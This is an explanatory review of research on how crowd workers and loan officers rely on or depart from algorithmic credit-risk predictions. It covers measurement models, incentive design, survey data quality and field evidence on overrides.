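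Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, checked whether researchers give participants enough information to work out the best decision, including how the researchers will score it. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment. In the other 29, participants may have had a different goal from the researchers', or reasonable but mistaken beliefs about the model.

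### The Grether model

Averaging is not always the right way to combine two judgements. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. Any weighted average of the two separate 6.5% estimates is still 6.5%, and the weight on advice is undefined because the estimates do not differ.

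A model named after the economist David Grether avoids this problem by working with odds. Applied to a warning about a borrower, it is

new odds of default = old odds × (strength of the warning)^a

where the strength is how many times more common the warning is among loans that default than among loans that borrowers repay. An exponent of 1 gives Bayes' rule, provided the warning is independent of what the person already knows. Suppose a participant starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and sees a warning with a strength of 4. The odds should become 1 to 1, or 50%. With an exponent of 0.5 the participant stops at 33%, and with an exponent of 1.5 they go on to 67%.

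Dreyfuss and Hoong, who apply the model to loan specialists, call an exponent above 1 automation bias and an exponent below 1 automation neglect. They show that when the signals follow a normal distribution, an exponent above 1 is equivalent to believing the AI is more precise than it is. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the exponent whether someone defers out of habit or weighs the evidence carefully but is wrong about the AI's accuracy. In the earlier example with independent errors, a weight of 0.7 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.6 for the less accurate person and about 2.3 for the person who is as accurate as the AI.

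Some researchers add a second exponent for the weight people give their own first estimate. Kovach and colleagues estimated 0.51 for the AI's recommendation and 0.78 for the participant's own estimate. They define neglect as giving the AI the smaller exponent, so their participants showed neglect by either definition. But the definitions can conflict. Exponents of 0.8 for the AI and 0.6 for oneself would be neglect by Dreyfuss and Hoong's definition and bias by Kovach and colleagues' definition.

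The model also fitted these participants poorly when they were most confident in their first estimates. When they first put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI recommended "More likely Over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. This recommendation was 2.75 times as common for people over 21 as for people under 21, so under Bayes' rule with independent errors, even a first estimate of 10% should have risen only to about 23%. So although these participants underweighted the AI overall, they seem to have overreacted to it in these cases. They may have had good reason to, since they made half of their first estimates in four seconds or less and were probably less certain than those estimates suggested. Two rival formulas predicted the answers better. A single exponent for "crowd workers" or "loan officers" could hide similar differences between kinds of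 loan file.

### Whom researchers have measured

In their April 2026 review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis looked for experiments since 2018 that tested whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They found 22 among 729 search results. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, so this literature is better suited to detecting too much trust in AI than too little. Ten used relative AI reliance as a measure.

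Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance, and their appendix illustrates the difficulty. It defines over-reliance as right decisions that people changed to wrong, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. For the participant in the table, that is 3 ÷ 30, or 10%, whereas the usual definition gives 70%. The appendix also inverts the fraction for weight on advice, which would turn 0.7 into 1.43. Anyone comparing rates from two studies has to check the denominator each used.

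Of the 22 studies reviewed, 20 used lay users or crowd workers. The other two were about medical diagnosis and identifying leaves. Two studies used loan data, both with crowd workers, so none of the 22 measured how loan officers rely on a model. Half of the studies acknowledged the limits of using laypeople. The review covered only peer-reviewed papers in two databases, so it would have missed working papers such as Dreyfuss and Hoong's. It shows that the standard measures are based mostly on studies of laypeople, but studies it did not cover may have tested professionals.

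The measures are also easier to use on crowd workers. Twenty of the studies recorded a first decision before showing the AI's advice, which a bank has little reason to do. And a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, so it can identify wrong approvals but not wrong rejections. To calculate full over- and under-reliance rates for loan officers, researchers would have to give them old loans with known outcomes, as Green and Chen did with crowd workers.

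## What crowd workers do with predictions about borrowers

Crowd workers in lending experiments move towards the model's estimates and accept many of its mistakes, but they also reject good advice. In three of the experiments below, participants who had a model's help scored lower on average than the model alone. Some of the workers' agreement with the model may come from haste rather than trust, and the two are hard to tell apart when a study pays a few cents per answer.

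### Learning the default rate

In their 2019 experiment, Green and Chen scored each estimate from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect), using the same formula that set the bonus. Participants who never saw the model's estimate averaged 0.757 on the loans, barely better than the 0.75 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Participants who saw the model's estimate from the start averaged 0.802. Those in the Update condition, who answered unaided before seeing it, averaged 0.813 on their final estimates. The model alone scored 0.823.

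Most of this improvement required no skill at judging individual borrowers. Since 26% of the 300 loans had ended in default, a person who answered 30% for every loan would have scored about 0.806, slightly more than the participants who saw the model's estimates from the start. Unaided laypeople seem mainly to have lacked a sense of how often borrowers default, which participants who saw the model's estimates picked up quickly. In the Update condition, participants estimated each loan's chance of default before seeing the model's figure for it. These initial estimates scored 0.799 on average, with a sharp improvement after the first loan, so they already had about three quarters of the condition's advantage over unaided participants.

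The weight on advice compares a person's first and final estimates for the same loan, so it misses what they learned from the model on earlier loans. Someone who has learned to answer as the model does will start close to its estimate and have little room to move. The measure can therefore understate how much a model has changed people's judgements.

Participants still relied on the model too little, since copying its estimates would have raised their average score. The shortfall was largest when Green and Chen showed participants the true outcome after each answer, and the average score fell to 0.779. Participants saw that each borrower had either repaid or defaulted, and many began to answer in the same all-or-nothing way. After the first loan, answers of 0% became 2.8 times as common. The right estimate for a borrower with a 20% risk of default is 20%, even though such a borrower will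 usually repay.

Green and Chen also asked participants how confident they were in their own decisions and how accurate they thought the model was. Higher ratings did not go with better performance in any condition. In two of the loan conditions, participants who rated the model as more accurate had seen it do worse. Participants relied more on the model's better predictions in only one of the five loan conditions with a model, the one that showed which facts had raised or lowered the estimate.

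These tests were hard to pass. Everyone saw the same model, and its accuracy differed between participants only because each judged a different set of 40 loans. Outside the feedback condition, nobody learned how any loan had turned out. Participants also had no information beyond the seven facts the model used, so they had little basis for spotting a bad prediction. The result is a serious problem for any policy that relies on people like these to catch a model's errors, but it isn't evidence that they trusted the model too much.

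In their comments afterwards, some participants said they had followed the model on nearly every loan, and one explained that it seemed more objective. Others said they had used it as a starting point or consulted it only when unsure, and some said they had ignored it.

### Estimating risk and deciding on a loan

If people reject more applicants after seeing a model's predictions, they may have come to think the applicants are riskier, or they may have become less willing to accept the same risk. Green and Chen designed their 2021 experiment to separate these explanations. Of the 2,140 participants, 1,100 judged home-improvement loans and 1,040 judged whether courts should release defendants before trial.

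Green and Chen needed to know both how risky an applicant seemed and what people decided. Asking the same person for both would have drawn attention to risk, even among participants who never saw the model's estimates. They therefore asked about a quarter of participants to estimate the risk for 40 applicants, and the rest to make yes-or-no decisions about 30. Half of each group saw the model's estimates. Green and Chen used the first group's average estimate for each applicant as a proxy for the risk that the second group perceived. They then fitted two curves relating perceived risk to the chance of rejection, one for decisions made with the model and one for decisions made without it.

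The model greatly lowered participants' estimates of default risk, from an average of 38.5% without it to 24.3% with it, and made them more accurate. The rejection rate was 22.1% without the model and 23.1% with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, though it should have fallen sharply if decisions had followed the estimates. On the fitted curves, participants who put an applicant's risk at 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejecting the applicant without the model and an 18.8% chance with it.

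Green and Chen's summary states that this shift reduced government aid by 8.3%. The figure comes from a simulation, in three steps:

1. Without the model, participants reject 22.2% of applicants.
2. If the model lowers perceived risk but people weigh risk as before, they reject 14.9%.
3. If the model also changes how people weigh risk, as the fitted curves imply, they reject 23.2%.

The 8.3 figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the last two rejection rates. It compares the simulated result with a scenario nobody has observed, in which people use the model as its supporters expect. Compared with having no model, approvals fall by one percentage point in the simulation.

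Green and Chen conclude that the model made participants more averse to risk. They report that their data rule out the alternative that it simply made people surer of their estimates, but another explanation seems harder to exclude. Participants who estimated risk could earn up to $1 for accuracy, while those who decided on loans had no such bonus and so had less reason to study the model's figures. If the deciders largely ignored the figures, their sense of the risk and their rejection rate would have stayed near the unaided level. They would then look risk-averse only because the analysis assumes they shared the other group's lower estimates. They can't have ignored the model entirely, though, because the share of their decisions that matched the loan's outcome fell from 72.2% without it to 70.5% with it, a small but statistically significant change.

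The model may also have changed how people used the percentage scale. Someone uneasy about a borrower might call the risk 40% before seeing the model's estimates. After learning that the model gives most borrowers much lower figures, the same person might say 25% and feel just as uneasy. Estimates would then fall without any change in decisions or attitudes to risk. The rapid learning in the 2019 experiment makes this plausible.

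On any of these readings, the model appears to influence the percentages participants give but has almost no effect on how many applications they reject. The effect also differed between the two tasks, so even within one pool of crowd workers, the result for one kind of decision was a poor guide to the result for another. In the court cases, the model made participants respond more strongly to risk, so they became more lenient towards defendants who seemed safe and harsher towards those who seemed dangerous. In the simulation, this widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

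### Right and wrong recommendations

In both of Green and Chen's experiments, the model gave a percentage and the participant made the decision. Other researchers have used models that recommend a decision, which lets them count how often people follow bad advice.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study with 121 people on Prolific. Each participant decided on 12 loan applications from Lending Club's records, using six facts about each loan and a model's recommendation to lend or not. Eight recommendations were right and four were wrong, judged by an estimate of which choice would bring the better return. One group saw only this information. A second also saw how much importance the model gave each fact, and a third saw the profit or loss that the model predicted for each choice.

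Over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations that people followed, was 62.0% with no explanation, 62.5% with the importance of each fact and 70.9% with the predicted profit or loss. The rise from 62.0% to 70.9% amounts to about one extra mistake for every three participants. With about 40 people in each group, the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. The pilot gives a reason to run a larger study but does not establish that predicted profits make people over-rely on recommendations.

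Across the three groups, participants followed 81.6% of the right recommendations and 64.9% of the wrong ones. The difference was significant, so they were not accepting advice blindly. But the average participant rejected about as many right recommendations (roughly 1.5 of eight) as wrong ones (1.4 of four). Participants' final accuracy was therefore 66.1%, close to the 66.7% they would have reached by following every recommendation.

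Everyone in the pilot received advice, so people who agreed with wrong recommendations may sometimes have made the same mistakes without them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) avoided this problem by having participants make a first decision before they saw the model's. The 306 participants, also from Prolific, judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, and the model was right about seven of them. One group saw only the model's advice. The others could also explore explanations, such as which facts mattered most or what change would have reversed the prediction, through a dashboard or one of three chat assistants. Two assistants followed a script, and one of these steered people towards the facts they had said mattered to them. The third ran on GPT-4 and answered questions in free text.

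| What participants saw | Wrong first decisions corrected after right advice | Right first decisions kept despite wrong advice | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted assistant | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted assistant with steering | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 assistant | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

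The group given only the model's advice relied on it too little. When the model disagreed with them, they switched to its answer only 31% of the time. In an earlier test, 20 people working without the model were right about 60% of the time, compared with 70% for the model. If participants in the main experiment were about as accurate as those 20, the model must have been right in most of their disagreements with it, and they would have made more correct predictions by switching more often.

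With explanations, people switched in about 57% of disagreements. They corrected more of their own mistakes but also gave up far more of their right answers, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The loss of right answers is the firmer finding, because the increase in corrected mistakes did not meet the strict significance threshold that He and colleagues set to account for testing several hypotheses. The GPT-4 group had the worst result, keeping only 11% of its right answers when the advice was wrong. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because that group was added as a follow-up and each person's figure rests on at most three loans. He and colleagues suggest that a fluent explanation gives people the illusion of understanding the model.

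Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, looked at a model's reported confidence in its predictions. They gave 288 Prolific participants eight practice loans with feedback and then eight more without it. The odds that participants agreed with the model were about 3.4 times as high when its reported confidence was high. At that ratio, someone who agreed with 60% of low-confidence predictions would agree with about 84% of high-confidence ones.

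Some of this agreement may have had little to do with the displayed confidence score. Each loan had its own score, and a loan the model is confident about may also look clear-cut to a person. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers would have to show different scores for the same loan.

The loans also made reasonable behaviour look like over-reliance. Cau and Spano told participants that the model was 83% accurate, which was true on its test data, but it was right on only five of the eight loans they chose. It was right on two of the four high-confidence predictions and three of the four low-confidence ones. A participant who believed the stated accuracy and trusted the confidence scores would have followed several wrong predictions for good reasons.

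Cau and Spano expected participants to decide more accurately when they saw how each fact contributed to the prediction, but the data did not meet their threshold for supporting this. Explanations did little to improve accuracy in any of these three studies, although they greatly increased agreement with the model in He and colleagues' experiment.

### Is deference just low effort?

Crowd workers earn more per hour if they finish sooner, and agreeing with a model is quick. Suppose that 20% of participants copy every prediction without reading the application, and that the others read carefully and follow half of the wrong predictions. Measured over-reliance is then

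(0.2 × 100%) + (0.8 × 50%) = 60%,

close to the 62% in Jakubik and colleagues' pilot. A researcher might conclude that the typical person accepts six in ten of a model's mistakes, when the typical person accepts five and a minority accepts them all.

The spread of individual results can help show whether a careless minority copied every recommendation or participants in general deferred moderately. In the pilot, participants' over-reliance rates had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about the same spread if every participant had the same 65% probability of following each of the four wrong recommendations. If a fifth of participants copied every recommendation and the average stayed the same, the spread would be about 28 points. The pilot's results therefore look more like general, moderate deference. The test is weak, because some wrong recommendations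 were probably more tempting than others, which would narrow the spread. Researchers could settle the matter by reporting how many participants followed every recommendation.

Careless participants can also make over-reliance look lower than it is among the rest. In the pilot, two of the four wrong recommendations were to lend, so a participant who approved every loan would have followed half of them. If 18% of a sample did this and everyone else followed 65% of wrong recommendations, measured over-reliance would fall to about 62%.

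Most of these researchers removed careless participants, some more strictly than others. Green and Chen used two attention questions in 2019, in addition to the comprehension test. Cau and Spano used five attention checks that stated the correct answer in the question. He and colleagues excluded 107 of the 352 people they recruited for their first four groups, because they failed at least one check or had missing data. Such checks catch people who do not read the questions, but not those who read them and then accept the model's answer to save time.

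Two results suggest that low effort isn't the whole explanation. In He and colleagues' experiment, the participants who gave up the most right answers spent almost three times as long on the study as those who gave up the fewest. They were not rushing, although part of that time must have gone on reading the assistant's replies, since the software required participants with a chat assistant to look at two kinds of explanation for each loan. Cau and Spano measured "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among participants who saw explanations, those who scored high on it were no more accurate than those who scored low. If laziness were the main cause of bad decisions, the high scorers would probably have been more accurate, although a questionnaire about enjoying thought is only a rough measure of how hard someone worked during the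 study.

### What the bonus rewards

Researchers pay bonuses for correct answers so that participants will think about their decisions. In these experiments, participants would have earned at least as much by copying the model as by thinking. The amounts below follow from the reported accuracy of the models and the participants.

| Experiment | Base pay | Largest possible bonus | Bonus for copying the model | Average participant's bonus |
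|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, 2019, estimate shown from the start | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.65 | $1.60 |
| Jakubik and colleagues | $1.50 | $0.48 | $0.32 | $0.32 |
| He and colleagues | £4.00 | £0.50 | £0.35 | £0.32 |

Deferring to the model was therefore sensible for workers who wanted to earn the most for the least work. It was also sensible for those who wanted to be accurate, since the model's predictions were usually at least as good as their own. A bonus of this kind cannot distinguish the two motives, because both lead to the same answers.

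The bonuses for accuracy were also too small to justify much extra thought. He and colleagues paid a flat £4, meant to work out at £8 an hour, or about 13p a minute, plus 5p for each correct decision. A participant who corrected two mistakes by thinking harder would earn another 10p, the pay for 45 seconds of work. Those who talked to the GPT-4 assistant took so long that their flat pay came to less than £4 an hour.

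Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed payment in 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers, published up to late 2023. Of the 88 that described what they paid, 47 combined base pay with a bonus, and most of the others paid only a flat amount. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amount. Kaur and colleagues argue that when participants come from a platform where people work for money, the payment may motivate them more than the stakes of the imagined decision do. They propose that researchers first decide which behaviour they want to encourage, then design the payment around it and publish their reasoning.

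A lending study could pay participants more for correctly overruling the model than for correctly agreeing with it. This would give them a reason to look for errors, but it could also lead them to overrule good advice. Kaur and colleagues reviewed how researchers pay participants but did not test how payment affects reliance on the model. None of the lending experiments varied the bonus for the same task, so they cannot show how much participants would still defer to the model if the stakes were higher.

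### Bogus respondents and chatbots

Some people who take online surveys make no attempt to answer truthfully. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a survey of 11,114 American adults from November 2024. The survey included four questions to which the honest answer was almost certainly no, such as whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station. One in ten said they had, and 18% answered yes to at least one of the four. A commercial screening system, which also checks for thoughtless or irrelevant written answers, flagged nearly half the sample.

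Those rates do not carry over directly to the lending experiments. Pew Research Center, which published the study, obtained the sample through Cint's Lucid Marketplace, a source of survey respondents, and set no demographic quotas. It also let in people the screening system would normally have turned away, so that it could study them. By contrast, the study by He and colleagues admitted only Prolific users who had finished more than 40 tasks with an approval rate above 90%, and then applied its own checks. Mercer does show how much the source of a sample matters, and that bogus respondents tend to say yes whatever the question, so in a lending experiment they might well approve every loan.

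Chatbots are a different problem, because a participant can use one and still give a relevant, careful-looking answer. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the times of their chats to 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Workers had used ChatGPT to answer or materially help with a response in 7,100 of the submissions, or 1%. The rate did not rise detectably over the period.

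The much higher 2023 estimate for Mechanical Turk, up to 46%, was for workers doing a writing task, which a chatbot can do almost entirely. Sehgal and colleagues instead counted submissions across more than 127,000 studies of all kinds. Counting workers rather than submissions gives a much higher figure even in their own data, where 68% of workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once but help appeared in only 1% of submissions. Prolific's data were also generally better than Mechanical Turk's.

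Mercer's team classed the answers of 1% of respondents to one open question as probably AI-generated because they had a recognisable AI style. The team may have missed subtler cases. Sehgal's figure is also 1%, but it measures something different, so the match is a coincidence. Mercer's 18% measures false answers, which people can give without AI. Because these figures measure different things, they could all be right.

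| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk estimate, 2023 | Workers who used AI on a writing task | Up to 46% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever used it on a study | 68% |
| Mercer | Respondents who claimed at least one near-impossible experience | 18% |
| Mercer | Respondents whose written answer was probably AI-generated | 1% |

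The 1% from Prolific could be somewhat too low or too high. About three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues could not see those chats. But their study included only regular ChatGPT users, who probably use it more than the average participant does. Workers also chose whether to share their records, though most had donated their chats months before anyone asked for their Prolific history.

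Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the submissions written with ChatGPT's help, and even they seem to have used it on only about one submission in twenty. Workers lost almost nothing by using ChatGPT, since researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions. Where a study's instructions clearly prohibited AI, researchers still approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision on record.

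Prolific's tool for detecting AI help checks only free text, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. In a lending experiment, the tool would miss a participant who asks a chatbot whether to approve a loan and then clicks "reject". But if 1% of participants did this, they could change an over-reliance rate by at most one percentage point. Chatbots also cannot explain the results of Green and Chen's experiments or Jakubik and colleagues' pilot, which all took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

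## When and why loan officers depart from the model

A crowd worker who rejects a model's advice can base that decision only on the application. A loan officer may also have spoken to the applicant, and has an employer, a target and perhaps a bonus to think about. Any of these can lead the officer to depart from the model's recommendation.

A deviation is deliberate if the officer could state a reason for it, even a bad reason or one the officer would not admit to. An officer who approves a weak application to meet a monthly target deviates deliberately. So does one who approves it because the applicant has just won a large contract that is missing from the model's data, but only this second decision benefits the bank. An officer who misreads a figure late in the day has no reason to give, so that deviation is noise. Prejudice can be deliberate or not, since some people know that they treat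 a group worse and others do so without realizing it.

Researchers cannot directly observe why officers depart from the model, but different causes should leave different patterns. Random departures are unrelated to whether borrowers repay. Self-interested departures should change when the employer changes how it pays officers. If officers hold one group of applicants to a higher standard, barely approved borrowers from that group should be more profitable than other barely approved borrowers. If officers have information that the model doesn't use, their departures should help predict repayment even after researchers account for the model's estimates.

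### How often officers depart from the model

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. The company's model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve an application, how much to lend, at what interest rate and for how long. The company assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the colleague who handled the application. The officer makes the final decision and must write down the reasons.

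The model had recommended rejecting 60.9% of 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The officers also offered more generous terms. Their average loan was 27% larger than the model's average recommendation, with an interest rate of 14.5% instead of 18.2% and a term of about 25 months instead of 17.

The 60.9% is the share of approved loans that the model had recommended rejecting, about 11,260 loans. It is not the rate at which officers overrule the model's recommendations to reject. That rate would be 75% if the model recommended rejecting 15,000 applications in all, and 23% if it recommended rejecting 50,000. The actual rate is unknown because Chinese privacy law bars the company from keeping information about applicants it turned down. The company told Chen and colleagues that officers rarely reject someone the model would approve.

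At a large American commercial bank, a formula called a scorecard rates business borrowers from 1 (safest) to 15 (riskiest), and a manager can then change the rating. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, examined 37,449 of these ratings from 2010 to 2018. The most common rating was 9. Managers changed more than a third of the scorecard's 9s, usually towards higher risk. They raised 3,133 to 10 or 11, lowered 1,304 to 8 or 7, and left 7,671 unchanged. Changes became less common over the period.

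Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied a different kind of lender, suppliers that let business customers pay later (trade credit). The suppliers subscribed to a service whose model scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. On average, the amount a customer owed differed from the recommended limit by 62%, although for a quarter of the loans the difference was virtually zero. The 62% measures departures from the model only if customers borrow as much as their supplier allows, which Costello and colleagues consider a reasonable assumption because the credit carries no interest.

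Officers often depart from the model at all three kinds of lender, but each lender had given at least some of its staff the power to do so. Software settles the clear cases in the German consumer lending that Züger and colleagues describe, so the rate of departures there is presumably much lower. How often officers depart from the model depends on the job as well as on the person.

### What leads them away

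When officers depart from the model, the reason they are most likely to give is soft information. In Zhejiang, one officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. Another wrote that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Chen and colleagues calculated the difference between the profit on each loan and an estimate of what the model's terms would have earned, as a percentage of the amount lent. This difference was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points more favourable to the officer when the officer's comments were long or contained soft information, such as family support or an explanation for a lawsuit.

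Procedure can keep officers close to a model they would otherwise overrule. Most of the suppliers Costello and colleagues spoke to needed the model's credit report to document each approval. Some had to follow the recommended limit strictly, and others needed a senior manager's consent to exceed it. For the experiment, the scoring service added a slider that let lenders raise or lower the recommended limit. The report then showed the new limit, so lenders could depart from the model and still have the paperwork they needed.

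The service gave the slider to a random half of its 428 lenders on 30 November 2018. The slider contained no new information about any customer, yet departures from the model's limits rose 18% more among lenders who had it than among the rest. Paperwork may not fully explain the difference, because the service also sent these lenders an email and ran a webinar urging them to use what they privately knew.

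A lender may also have aims that are not included in the model. Suppliers extend credit partly to win orders, and a bank might want to support minority-owned businesses. A loan officer who departs from the model can therefore be following the employer's policy even if more borrowers default as a result.

Pay seems to influence which way officers depart from the model. The Zhejiang company judged its officers largely on how many loans they approved, and displayed everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. Its officers overruled the model mostly to approve loans. The American bank judged its rating managers on how much risk they took, while other staff brought in the deals. When these managers overruled the model, they mostly raised the risk rating. Two lenders are too few to establish the pattern, and the Zhejiang officers' approvals may have another explanation, since the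 company had brought back human judgement partly to reach borrowers its model would miss.

Better evidence comes from a policy change at the Zhejiang company. In July 2024, it began giving equal weight in officers' pay to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on recent ones. After the change, comments about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains over the model's terms. Previously, officers had done worse with borrowers from their own hometown and with applications from remote areas, where they could not easily supervise the colleagues who prepared them. These losses shrank, but those associated with falling behind colleagues in approvals grew. The company also separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, so the new pay policy may not have caused all of these changes.

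Some officers trust themselves more than the model. One in Zhejiang, citing more than ten years of experience, said "we have better judgement than the model". Chen and colleagues used two indirect signs of such distrust. Officers' terms did worse by about 0.5 percentage points when the officer had asked for documents that the model had already processed, and by about 1.5 points when the borrower had loans from other lenders, a complication that the model should handle better. Neither sign is conclusive, because asking for a business permit may be ordinary diligence and an officer can misjudge a complicated borrower without distrusting the model.

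### Testing whether an override carries information

If officers approve 100 loans against the model's advice and 18 of the borrowers default when the model predicted 30, the officers seem to have picked out people who were safer than their files suggested. If the model's estimates were accurate and the officers knew nothing more about these borrowers, 18 or fewer defaults would occur in fewer than one in 200 such batches.

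Other explanations are possible. The model may overstate the risk of everyone with such scores, or the economy may have improved since developers trained the model. The bank could check for this by looking at borrowers with the same scores who received loans without an override, for example before it adopted its current cut-off. Officers may also have changed the terms. If they lent less than the applicant asked for, the smaller debt may have prevented some defaults. Finally, an officer may have spotted something in the recorded data that the model missed. The override would then carry information, but a better model could find the same information in the data.

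A good average can also hide a lot of guesswork. If officers knew something useful about 60 of the borrowers, who default at a rate of 10%, and picked the other 40 at random, the expected number of defaults is

(60 × 10%) + (40 × 30%) = 18.

An override can help predict repayment and still lose money. When 82 of 100 borrowers repay and 18 default, the loans are profitable only if a default costs less than about 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns. If a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, the 100 loans together lose as much as 98 repaid loans would earn.

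The bank cannot check overrides towards rejection in this way, because it never sees whether those applicants would have repaid. If the model predicts 10 defaults among 100 applicants and officers reject them all, the bank cannot tell whether 40 would have defaulted or only five. Defaults can show that an officer is too generous, but an officer who is too cautious can repeat the same mistake for years without leaving any evidence.

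If a lender assigns applications at random, researchers can estimate the default rate of some rejected applicants by comparing strict officers with lenient ones. Suppose a strict officer approves 60 of 100 applicants, of whom 6 default, and a lenient officer approves 70 of 100 similar applicants, of whom 10 default. The lenient officer's 10 extra loans led to 4 extra defaults, so the applicants on whom the two officers differ have a default rate of about 40%. If the model had predicted 20% for them, the strict officer was right to reject them. This method works only if the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves, and it needs far more than 200 applications to be reliable. It also can't estimate the default rate of applicants whom every officer rejects.

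Lenders can also reduce a loan instead of refusing it. The suppliers in the slider experiment often cut a customer's credit slightly and could then see whether the customer paid.

### Where departures improved lending

The slider experiment is strong evidence that lenders' departures from the model can reflect information about their customers, because lenders were randomly assigned to the slider and the two groups should have known their customers equally well. Costello and colleagues followed payments through February 2019. The share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell 13% more among lenders with the slider. Their customers' credit scores from an outside agency also rose two to three points more, on a scale from 0 to 100. These lenders did not increase their total lending, but made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases.

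Lenders with the slider did better only with privately held customers that had no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. With public companies, and with private ones that used social media, the model's limits worked just as well. This fits the idea that lenders help when they know something missing from the model's data. With customers that many suppliers competed for, lenders with the slider had worse payment records than lenders without it. They may have accepted this to win business, since their orders grew 68% more. The order figures can't confirm this, because they cover all of each lender's customers together.

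Two months is a short period for judging credit, and Costello and colleagues did not register in advance which kinds of customer they would compare. Suppliers may also know more about a customer than a bank does, because they see how often and how much the customer orders, so a bank that gave its loan officers a slider might gain less.

At lenders where officers decide on individual applications, benefits seem to come from a small number of corrections. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and a model assessed loan applications together. They varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether evaluators saw the model's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the model alone.

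In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explained that the model was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. Evaluators improved on it in a relatively small set of cases where it was wrong, and frequent disagreement made decisions worse. For example, if a model is right on 90 of 100 applications and an officer overrules it six times, correctly five times, the number of right decisions rises to 94. If the officer instead overrules it 25 times, correcting eight mistakes but reversing 17 correct decisions, the total falls to 81.

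The evaluators therefore needed a way to tell which recommendations to doubt. Wang and colleagues found that one useful sign was a contradiction among the factors the model highlighted. Evaluators disagreed with the model more often in such cases, and their disagreements were more likely to be right. Showing them the model's rationale did not greatly increase how often they disagreed, but it made them more selective. Disagreements that arose only because people and the model reached decisions differently added no value. Lu said the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without a significant increase in risky approvals. The claim about wrongful rejections depends on knowing or estimating how the rejected applicants would have repaid.

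Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators at a large Asian microloan company improved on the model only when they had both a large volume of information about the applicant and an explanation of the model's prediction. With both, they reduced the default rate below what the model achieved alone, and the gap in outcomes between men and women narrowed. The explanation seems to have prompted them to think again and connect it with facts that the model had overlooked. The crowd workers in He and colleagues' study, who abandoned more correct answers when shown explanations, had little beyond the application to compare the explanations with.

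People may also be more useful when conditions change suddenly. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied American car loans before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Some lenders automate many more decisions above a certain credit score, so software is more likely to assess applicants just above that score than similar applicants just below it. Before the pandemic, the two groups' default rates did not differ significantly. After it began, loans that software had approved defaulted more often than those that people had approved. Human underwriters had responded to the pandemic by lending less, for shorter periods and against a smaller share of the car's value. The comparison covers mainly applicants with fairly high credit scores. Interest rates on the automated loans also rose, which may explain some of the additional defaults.

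### Where software did better alone

The largest experiment suggests the opposite. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a major American car lender that randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or to software that decided alone. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The team's 2021 slides describe about two million applications from more than 4,000 dealerships, which resulted in 140,000 loans. Profit on the underwriters' loans was 26.4%. On the software's loans, profit was 2.7 percentage points higher and the default rate was 1.6 points lower.

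The underwriters and the model performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on risky and complex ones, which are the cases a bank might send to a person. This contradicts the common assumption that human judgement is most valuable in difficult cases. A case may be difficult because some facts would only come out in conversation, or just because it has many recorded facts that are hard to combine.

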